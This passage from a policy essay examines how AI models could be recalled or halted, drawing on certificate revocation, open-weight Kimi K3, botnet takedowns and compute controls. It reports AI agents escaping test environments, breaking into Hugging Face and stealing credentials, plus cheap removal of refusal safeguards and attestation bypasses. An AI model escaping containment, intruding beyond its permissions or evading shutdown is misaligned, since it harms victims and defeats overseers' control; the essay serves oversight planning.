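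Before issuing a certificate for a website, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name. One way is for the applicant to add a random code to the domain's public DNS record (DigiCert, 2024). In July 2024 DigiCert, a large certificate authority, found that it had left out the underscore required before some of these codes. The error affected 83,267 certificates held by 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*, and industry rules required DigiCert to revoke all the certificates within 24 hours.

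DigiCert sent out its warning at 22:36 UTC on 29 July, according to its incident report (Rowley, 2024). Thirteen hours later, it learned that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, had gone to court. Alegeus, which runs employee benefits websites for US companies, sued for breach of contract, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. Less than four hours before the deadline, a Utah court temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert confirmed that Alegeus had agreed to terms allowing revocation under the industry's rules, so the contract clauses that O'Brien and colleagues recommend may not be enough to prevent such an order.

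The order protected one customer, but within an hour DigiCert had postponed the deadline for every customer to 3 August. Operators of critical services had also been asking for more time. DigiCert had planned to refuse every extension, so it had no list of customers who needed one. When it invited requests, so many arrived that its staff could not sort them before the new deadline, so it gave everyone the longest delay except customers who reported that they had finished replacing their certificates.

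Many customers did not see the warning in time, and some thought the email was a fraud. Most customers still replaced certificates by hand. DigiCert finished revoking the website certificates on 3 August, about 117 hours after the warning. DigiCert (2024) told customers that the public revocation lists could take up to four more hours to show the changes.

A commenter on the incident report argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have left Alegeus no time to get a court order, but it would also have cut off critical services without warning. CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the body that sets rules for certificate authorities, discusses such orders under the heading "An existential threat".

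An AI host could avoid much of this dilemma by deciding in advance which customers cannot safely stop at once. If those customers account for 2% of a model's use, and the host gives them 24 hours to move to a fallback while cutting off everyone else immediately, the delay adds 0.02 × 24 = 0.48 share-hours (share of use multiplied by hours of delay). Giving every customer DigiCert's 117 hours could add as many as 117 share-hours.

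## Recalling weights that anyone can download

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because only a few companies held its weights. Moonshot AI gave up that option for Kimi K3 when it published the model's weights on 27 July 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Moonshot can still switch off K3 on its own servers, but a recall would depend on everyone else who has a copy.

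### Eleven days on Moonshot's servers

Moonshot released K3 as a hosted model on 16 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it before its weights came out. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which had previously been the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, which the leading models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

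In the other test, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and the testers had built in a route for the attacker.

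K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions of those models would have been less helpful to an attacker.

These results were weak grounds for a halt, since four hosted models had already completed the same attack. They were also incomplete, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few tests, and the testers based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. In August, K3 got out of another group's test environment and onto the open internet, according to a letter from Ro Khanna to the US commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). If that had happened when K3 was only hosted, Moonshot could have withheld the weights during an investigation.

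### Running Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, so it fits on a two-terabyte disk. Downloading it takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Running Kimi K3 is much harder than downloading it. NVIDIA (2026) tested it on eight of its newest data-centre chips. One user got it working on 16 older ones, according to *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a report posted on Hugging Face. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a full commercial service, according to the cloud company Northflank. But users can rent the chips. The cloud company Hyperstack had K3 answering questions on 28 July, one day after the release and eleven minutes after starting the software. The *Kimi K3* page on Vast.ai, a chip rental marketplace, offers the model on demand, along with heavily compressed versions that need only one machine.

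The licence leaves Moonshot some influence. A company that sells access to K3 and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot should therefore know who most of the large hosts are, and it could require them by contract to stop hosting K3 on request. Companies that use K3 internally don't need an agreement, according to TechInformed. Companies that build it into a customer chatbot don't need one either, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Moonshot may have no record of either group.

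### Who a recall could still reach

If Moonshot and several governments agreed to recall K3, they could ask Hugging Face to remove the weights, but other copies would remain. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that open weights also circulate as torrents, which users share directly with one another, so there is no single site to close.

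Stopping the copies already in use would be up to the hosts, cloud companies and deployers in the table below. A cloud company that rents out chips may not know what its customers are running on them.

Nobody has published a breakdown of K3's use. Stanford HAI, a research institute, says the adoption of open models is inherently hard to measure because people can run them on their own machines. The shares below are guesses.

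| Who acts | What they can do | Guessed share of K3's use |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Prevent new downloads | None directly |
| Moonshot and others selling access | Switch K3 off for their customers | 80% |
| Cloud companies renting out chips | Close the accounts of customers running K3 | 10% |
| Large deployers with their own chips | Shut down their copies | 7% |
| Everyone else | Decide for themselves | 3% |

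The estimate in the second row is 80% mainly because few organisations will dedicate eight or more of the most expensive chips to one model when they can pay for each request. The market for open models as a service is also large. Open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests passing through the web platform Vercel in June 2026, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. But such figures leave out private copies, so the true share could easily be 60% rather than 80%. It would be far lower for a small model that runs on a laptop.

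If the sellers stopped after one day, the cloud customers after five and the large deployers after ten, while everyone else carried on, the total over 30 days would be

0.80 × 24 + 0.10 × 120 + 0.07 × 240 + 0.03 × 720 ≈ 70 share-hours

(share of use multiplied by hours), compared with 720 if nobody stopped. A recall could therefore end most ordinary use of K3, though the most dangerous users could be among the remaining 3%.

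The sellers are also in different countries. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that an American ban would leave the model available to the rest of the world, including attackers. A recall led by Moonshot would be more likely to work, because its contracts apply across borders.

### What the House chairs found

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it,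 rename it and pass it on inside another product.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it. Before then, a Cursor user who received a recall notice for the Moonshot model would have had no reason to suspect that it affected Cursor.

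DoorDash, a food delivery company, had put 25 Chinese model families into substantial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost at once. If a recall set a deadline of a few days, DoorDash would therefore comply quickly for most of its systems and request an extension for at least one. If every large deployer in the estimate above needed more than 30 days, the total would rise from about 70 to 103 share-hours.

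Three companies are too few to represent American business, and the chairs chose them as illustrations. The chairs also want Washington to support American open-weight models, so they have reason to stress dependence on Chinese ones. Still, the companies supplied the details about their own systems, and DoorDash's answer partly weakens the comparison with Huawei.

The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The first two would help companies find K3 in a recall, and the ban would reduce the number of critical systems that had to replace it quickly.

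The Trump administration had considered other measures in July, including trade restrictions on Chinese developers and an order making American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. According to Tom's Hardware, officials hoped that purchasing rules and public pressure would persuade companies to drop the models without a ban. Nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to the government to oppose restrictions, according to *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

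### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Developers have tried to take back open weights before. On 15 April 2024, a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and published the weights of two of the three sizes. About a day later it took the weights down, explaining that it had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, which Microsoft required before release.

By then people had downloaded both models, and they soon uploaded copies to Hugging Face. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had little legal basis to object. More than a year later the copies were still there, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, still offered the larger model. Microsoft never released the third size, and delaying the other two uploads by a day would have kept those models back as well.

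The company Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. The deletion broke programs that fetched the model from that page each time someone installed them. Their maintainers fixed them by pointing them to a copy elsewhere on the site. Programs with the weights already on disk kept working.

Neither company asked users to stop, so these cases provide little evidence of how many users would have complied. They do show that a developer can't remove a popular model from the internet by deleting its own page. Hugging Face could have blocked the copies too, at least until someone altered a file and changed its hash.

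### How software registries remove packages

Software registries have much more practice at removing dangerous files. Programmers download ready-made packages of code from npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and attackers regularly upload malicious ones. When npm's staff confirm that a package is malicious, they delete it and usually put an empty placeholder under its name so that nobody can reuse the name. They also publish a warning that programmers see if they run npm's audit command on a project that contains the package.

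PyPI has two milder measures. A package's owner can "yank" a faulty version, after which the installer skips it unless a project specifies exactly that version. PyPI's administrators can also quarantine a suspicious project, which prevents new installations while they investigate and is easy to reverse. In the first few months after quarantine came into use in August 2024, they quarantined about 140 projects and later released only one. According to PyPI's review of 2025, they dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day.

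On 8 September 2025 an attacker tricked a maintainer of several popular npm packages with a fake security email and published malicious versions of 18 of them. The 18 packages, which include chalk and debug, normally had about 2.6 billion downloads a week in total. The added code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments made in a user's browser. The security company Aikido noticed it almost immediately, and the maintainer and npm removed most of the malicious versions within about two hours. According to the security company Wiz, in that time the code reached one in ten of the cloud environments the company examined, mainly because automated systems fetch new versions without anyone's approval.

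Removing the code from npm didn't delete those copies. A website built during the two hours kept sending the malicious code to visitors until its owner rebuilt it. Website owners had good reason to rebuild, since the code could steal from their customers, and they could install the previous version in minutes. The holder of a recalled AI model may have no such replacement.

Download sites for models could still copy several of these practices. Quarantine would suit the first hours of a halt, when the evidence is uncertain. The programs that load weights could also check each file's hash against a public list of recalled models and warn the user of a match, as npm's audit command does for vulnerable packages. Anyone could turn off the check, but an insurer running a model on its own servers probably wouldn't.

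### Encrypting the weights

A developer that wants to be able to recall the weights it distributes can encrypt them. Some recent processors have a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't read. Before running the model, the processor sends the developer a signed statement, called an attestation, that it is genuine and is running approved software. The developer's server then sends the decryption key straight to the protected area. To recall the model, the developer stops sending keys.

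*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, a 2024 test of Nvidia's H100 chip, found that the protection slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. In 2025 Google began selling Gemini for use on customers' own servers, with Nvidia's version of the technology protecting the model.

Determined server owners can defeat hardware attestation. In October 2025, researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In an attack called TEE.fail, they used it to extract the secret keys behind Intel and AMD attestations, which let them forge attestations and also undermine the protection on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which its owner has. If one owner extracts the weights and posts them, the developer can't recall that copy.

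### Permission that expires

A key gives little control if the model can run indefinitely once it has loaded. The developer can instead grant permission for a fixed period, after which the protected software stops the model unless it has received a renewal. If operators' permissions expire at evenly spread times, the average copy runs for half a period after the developer stops renewing them. A recall would therefore leave 12 share-hours of use with a 24-hour period and 360 with a 30-day period.

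If permission to run the model lasts only a short period, a failure of the developer's server would shut down every customer within a day, so hospitals could reasonably ask for longer. Expiry also works only if the weights are encrypted, since someone with a readable copy can delete the part of the program that checks for permission.

*OML: Open, Monetizable, and Loyal AI* (2024) proposes a model that would give useful answers only to questions accompanied by the owner's permission. The first version instead trains secret responses into the model so that the owner can recognise unlicensed copies, and hosts pay a deposit that they lose if caught. That may deter a commercial host, but it doesn't stop the model from running, and researchers have since found ways to get round many secret responses of this kind. For very large models, expiring permission is a plausible addition to encryption,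 but nobody has published a test of it on a model as large as K3.

### Training a model to resist modification

Other researchers accept that copies will remain in use and try to make them less dangerous. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained a model against simulated attackers. In each round, the attacker retrained a copy of the model to restore a dangerous skill, and the researchers adjusted the original to make that retraining less effective. The safeguards withstood many attacks, some of up to 5,000 training steps.

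Qi, Wei and colleagues later found that small changes to an attack could defeat this method or a similar one (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). In some cases, reordering the training examples was enough.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of such text, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. K3 is about 400 times larger and may be able to work out more of what a filter removes.

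According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and exercises for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding. It's hard to say how well this will work, because finding security flaws takes much the same skill as fixing ordinary bugs.

Safeguards added after training are cheap to remove. According to the House chairs' figures, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Zhipu's newest open-weight model refused about 95% of harmful requests as released, but only 3% to 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400.

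### The dispute over open weights

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* summarises the competing proposals that AI industry leaders published in late July 2026, as K3's weights came out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build powerful open models, but did not support a blanket ban. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, organised a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

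Both camps know that nobody can take back published weights. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave this as the reason for delaying his company's open-weight model in July 2025, a year before OpenAI signed Huang's letter. The camps disagree about whether this is a defect. For Amodei and others who want testing before release, it makes mistakes permanent. For many supporters of open models, it protects users from losing a model because a company or government changed its mind, as Fable 5's customers lost theirs in June. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that wide access guards against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments.

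Huang also argued that open models give defenders more tools. OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, carrying out about 17,600 actions in its systems over four and a half days. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to decrypt the material they left behind, so it did not have to depend on OpenAI.

Attackers can use open models in the same way. Several large South Korean financial institutions suffered breaches in September and early October, and the House chairs cite public reports that the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The chairs also report that an American developer found Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

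The case for publishing weights is strongest when attackers already have tools as good as the model, because defenders then gain more than attackers. It was reasonably strong for K3, which was well behind the leading models. It is much weaker for the first open model with a new dangerous skill, because defenders need time to repair their systems and a recall can't give them that time. Moonshot now makes a similar distinction, saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

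Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and calls for more evidence about them. China's policy may also reduce the disagreement. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

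### Releasing in stages

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can host the model first, while recall is still possible. K3's developer did this for eleven days. To take invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a serious danger nobody has noticed, and that each month of hosted use and testing would reveal half of the remaining dangers. The chance that an unnoticed danger remains would be about 3.9% after eleven days and 0.6% after three months. A week or two is clearly little time for testers who, as with K3, can run only some of their tests.

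During the hosted stage, the developer should try to make the model as dangerous as possible, because somebody will try that once the weights are public. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025, retraining it for biology and hacking before deciding to publish. Next, the developer could give encrypted weights to a few hosts, so that customers could choose a supplier and the developer could still withdraw the keys. It could then offer the weights to people who registered. Hugging Face already lets developers require registration, and with a register they would at least know whom to warn.

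Waiting to publish puts developers such as Moonshot at a disadvantage, because they attract users by publishing quickly and a rival may publish something similar in the meantime. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019. Two graduate students published their own version of the largest in August, before OpenAI released its own.

Someone may also leak the weights. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later a torrent of the weights appeared on the message board 4chan.

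## Stopping operators who will not cooperate

Some operators will ignore a halt notice because they use the model to commit crimes. Police and security companies already deal with similar operators when they take down botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and secretly control. Like the copies of an open-weight model, a botnet's machines may be spread across many countries, and no one can switch them all off from one place.

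### From mapping to clean-up

In the simplest design, the malicious software on an infected computer gets its orders by regularly contacting a control server at an address written into its code. Investigators find that address by studying samples of the software or by deliberately infecting a computer of their own. They then trace the server to the company that hosts it and look for backup servers.

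Next, they ask courts for permission to seize the servers and redirect the domain names. Infected computers that look up a redirected name reach a sinkhole, a server run by the investigators that records which computers are infected and passes on no criminal orders. Police in different countries usually act on the same day, because the criminals could use any server still running to connect the infected computers to new servers.

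The malicious software remains on the victims' machines. Internet providers can warn the owners, or investigators can use the captured server to send a command that stops or deletes the software. Deleting it remotely usually requires a court's permission, because it changes the computers of people who have done nothing wrong.

### Conficker and Coreflood

Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in November 2008, had no fixed control address. Each day it calculated 250 domain names from the date, and its author had to register only one of them to send orders. Researchers worked out the calculation, so they could produce the lists in advance. In February 2009 Microsoft, domain name organisations and security companies formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the names before the author could use them.

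The author then released a version that would calculate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, under more than 100 different endings such as .com and national codes. The group had only weeks to get registries around the world to block them. Each infected computer would try 500 of the day's names, or 1%, so a single missed name would let the author reach about 1% of the computers that day. If the group had missed one name every day for a month, the author could have reached about 26% of them.

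Blocking domains also became less effective because the new version let infected computers pass orders directly to one another, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*. The Conficker Working Group said its biggest success was keeping the author from taking control, and its biggest failure was leaving the computers infected (iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*). Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reported that millions of computers still had the worm in January 2011.

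US authorities went further with Coreflood, password-stealing software that had infected more than 2 million computers. On 11 April 2011 they filed a complaint against 13 unnamed defendants, and a court let them seize 29 domain names and send infected computers a command to stop the software, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The next day they seized five control servers and started two substitutes (U.S. government (2011)).

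The stop command worked because Coreflood was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check who had sent its orders, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). The software started again whenever an infected computer restarted, so the substitute servers had to keep repeating the command. Within about ten days, daily contacts from infected US computers fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000. The government was wary of deleting the software without the owners' agreement. The FBI later removed it from about 19,000 computers whose owners had consented in writing.

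### Emotet's return and TrickBot's survival

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. German investigators began working on it in August 2018. In late January 2021, police in eight countries took over its servers and sent infected computers an update that would delete Emotet on 25 April. They also passed details of the victims to national computer emergency teams, according to Eurojust.

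Emotet returned that November, less than ten months after the takedown. Its operators rebuilt it by installing it on computers already infected with TrickBot, another botnet, which had survived a takedown the year before.

Microsoft and its partners spent months mapping TrickBot before a US court let them act against it in October 2020. They disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified, then 58 of the 59 that the operators added. By 18 October they had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%. One hosting company cut off a server within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. But the operators remained free and could still reach some infected computers, and they resumed large campaigns within months. Police were still targeting TrickBot's infrastructure in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

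The same criminals may also start again with a new botnet. Pyotr Levashov ran the Storm botnet, then Waledac, then Kelihos, and was still running Kelihos when police arrested him in 2017, according to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*.

### Deleting PlugX from other people's computers

PlugX is spying software used by hackers linked to the Chinese government. One version spread through USB drives and kept contacting an internet address that its operators had abandoned. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7 and found that tens of thousands of infected machines were contacting it every day.

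This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent the command to every infected machine, but let each country's authorities decide whether to use it there. In the United States, the FBI tested the command to make sure it would not affect other files, and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By early January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

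The command could not reach computers that were disconnected from the internet, and it did not clean infected USB drives. Anyone who plugged one in later could start the infection again.

### Sality's 23 years

Computers infected with the Sality malware passed orders to one another, so there was no control server to seize. This helped Sality survive from 2003 until 31 August 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike and authorities in four countries disrupted it. Each infected computer kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), the malware accepted any machine that answered correctly, so the company could join the network and replace real members on the lists with its own sinkholes. Meanwhile, police acted against the websites from which infected computers downloaded new malware.

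The operation cut more than 15,000 computers off from the operator. It did not remove the malicious software already on them. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security charity, is working with internet providers to warn the computers' owners. According to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026), authorities announced no arrests, and the operator may try to rebuild.

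Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the weeks before the takedown (The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026)). Sality controlled up to a million computers at its peak, so it had done much of its harm long before the operation.

### Preparation and repeat takedowns

| Botnet | Preparation | Action | What happened afterwards |
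|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | About 3 months after the worm appeared | Daily blocking from February 2009 | Author kept out, but millions of computers still infected in 2011 |
| Coreflood | Complaint one day before the seizures, after a longer investigation | Seizures on 12 April 2011, then weeks of stop commands | No known return |
| TrickBot | Months | 94% of known servers disabled within 12 days | Large campaigns resumed within months |
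| Emotet | About 29 months | Servers taken over in January 2021, deletion in April | Returned in under 10 months |
| PlugX | 11 months from control of the address to the first US warrant | Deletion over about 5 months | Infected USB drives remained |
| Sality | Work since 2017 | Coordinated action on 31 August 2026 | Too early to know |

These cases are well known, so they are not a reliable guide to how often botnets return. They do suggest that a 30-day halt could end before investigators had prepared their first action against a criminal group. Investigators would prepare faster if they already knew which servers the group used and had contacts at the hosting companies.

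Investigators may also have to act repeatedly. In June 2026 police took action against StealC, software that steals passwords. In November they dismantled another 102 of its servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

Suppose each takedown takes 60 days to prepare, the operators need 10 days to rebuild, and investigators start preparing again when the network returns. The network will be offline for 10 days in every 70, or a seventh of the time. If investigators cut their preparation to 5 days, it will be offline two-thirds of the time. A standing team is therefore much more useful than one that disbands after the first seizure.

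### Stolen access to AI models

Microsoft used similar methods against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, the company discovered in late July 2024 that people were using customer keys stolen from public websites to produce illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service. The group altered what the AI services could do and resold access to them, with instructions for making sexual images, including fake ones of celebrities (Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025)).

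Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys itself, but the group could look for others. In December 2024, about five months after the discovery, Microsoft sued ten people whose names it did not yet know. A US court let the company seize a website connected to the group. The Record reports that some members then blamed one another, while others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the alleged developers and said it was preparing to refer cases to the police.

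The methods used against botnets suited this case because the group depended on a website that a court could order seized and on models that remained on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft did not publish a figure for how much misuse the seizure prevented, so the case shows that such an action is possible but provides little evidence of how well it works.

Police could also seize a server on which criminals ran their own copy of an open-weight model, but the criminals could put another copy on a new server the same day. A botnet operator who loses contact with 15,000 infected computers has to infect more, whereas someone selling access to an open-weight model needs only a backup of the weights, some chips and a way to tell customers the new address. Arresting the sellers or cutting off their access to chips would probably have a more lasting effect than seizing one server.

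If criminals run a model on hijacked computers, the computers' owners will usually want to remove it. The owner of servers powerful enough to run Kimi K3 might well notice a higher electricity bill or slower service, but a small model could run unnoticed on many more machines.

### Two companies investigating the same attack

Even a developer that wants to stop its model may not know what the model is doing. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July 2026 that agents it was testing had carried out that month's attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a highly capable research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

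| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents begin reaching the internet |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own tests |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI starts containing the agents |
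| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using that family of research models |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version that was still running |

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days before they realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already detected the theft of two of the credentials and replaced them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If the companies had compared server names and stolen credentials on 17 July, they might have made the connection then.

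Several other organisations had to help. Hugging Face had called in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). JFrog, which makes software that OpenAI used in its test environment, worked with OpenAI to check fixes for the flaws the agents had found. OpenAI also had to remove files the agents had stored with another company, and brought in CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

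OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the tests. On 27 June an alert led staff to unusual activity in the same type of evaluation, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The company took a compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the day before the agents began reaching the internet.

OpenAI had difficulty finding every copy of the research model even though it controlled the model. It shut down the last known version nine days after starting to contain the agents. A halt involving many companies could take much longer.

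### Lawful owners with offline copies

Botnet methods work poorly when someone has lawfully downloaded a model and runs it offline. Authorities have no server to seize and no way to send the computer a remote command. The owner also hasn't hijacked anyone's computer, so a court could not rely on the same grounds as in the Coreflood and PlugX cases. A government might need emergency powers or a new law to order the owner to stop.

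Isolating the copy, as CrowdStrike did with computers infected by Sality, would not help either, because the model can run without outside commands. If the owner refuses to shut it down, the authorities have to find the machine and either gain physical access to it or cut its power.

PlugX revealed its location by contacting Sekoia's address every day, but an offline model sends no such signal. Purchase records for large groups of chips could help investigators find a copy of Kimi K3, although they would not show which model the chips were running. They would help little with a model that runs on an ordinary laptop.

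### Countering a model that spreads itself

In a more extreme case, an AI system could copy itself onto computers around the world and resist attempts to stop it. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems but did not become a worldwide network. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have examined how governments might respond to such a network.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that identifying who was responsible was important to the international response. This can be difficult. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility. During a larger attack, a government might blame a hostile country and retaliate before anyone had identified the AI system.

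Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers agree on how to escalate a warning and practise doing so. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

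*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assessed three drastic measures that the United States might take alone at short notice. All three could do great harm, and none was likely to be reliable.

One option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that might damage computers and power systems. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses could take about 150 explosions, and many data centres might keep working because their buildings would shield the equipment. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and respond with their own weapons. Damage to electricity and communications could also make it harder for people to fight the AI system.

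Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI system to spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considered disrupting the domain name system and the system that directs traffic between networks, and physically disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, and many private connections would remain. A capable AI system might find other routes. People could lose access to banking, emergency services and the control systems of power plants. The copies already running would survive, and people would have to coordinate removing them without the internet.

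The third measure was to release specialised AI programs to remove the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These programs remain speculative, and people could lose control of them too. A modest precedent is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003 to delete the Blaster worm and install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and a US Navy network. A program that could defeat a sophisticated AI system would have to be far more capable than Welchia, so a mistake in its design could do much more damage.

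Vermeer concludes that preventing such a situation matters most and that governments should plan together before a crisis. Governments that can identify the machines running the AI system may have less destructive options, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres.

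## Cutting off computing power

Model weights do nothing until someone runs them on chips, and chips, unlike weights, cannot be copied in seconds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the usual case for controlling chips: large amounts of computing power are easy to detect, sellers can refuse particular buyers, and inspectors can measure how much someone has. Controlling chips works much better for some models than for others.

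### From server racks to laptops

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is roughly

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8,

plus some room for the text the model is working on. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each. At the same precision, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4.5 gigabytes.

| | Kimi K3 | Model with 8 billion weights |
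|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 1,560 gigabytes | 4.5 gigabytes |
| Hardware that can run it | 16 Nvidia H200 chips in two servers | An ordinary laptop |
| Power | Up to about 20 kilowatts | Under 0.1 kilowatts |
| Who can cut it off | The owner, and often a cloud company or data centre operator | The owner |

Limiting computing power is therefore a useful way to control K3 but almost useless for the smaller model. Even K3 needs only a small part of the capacity of a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

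### Closing a cloud account

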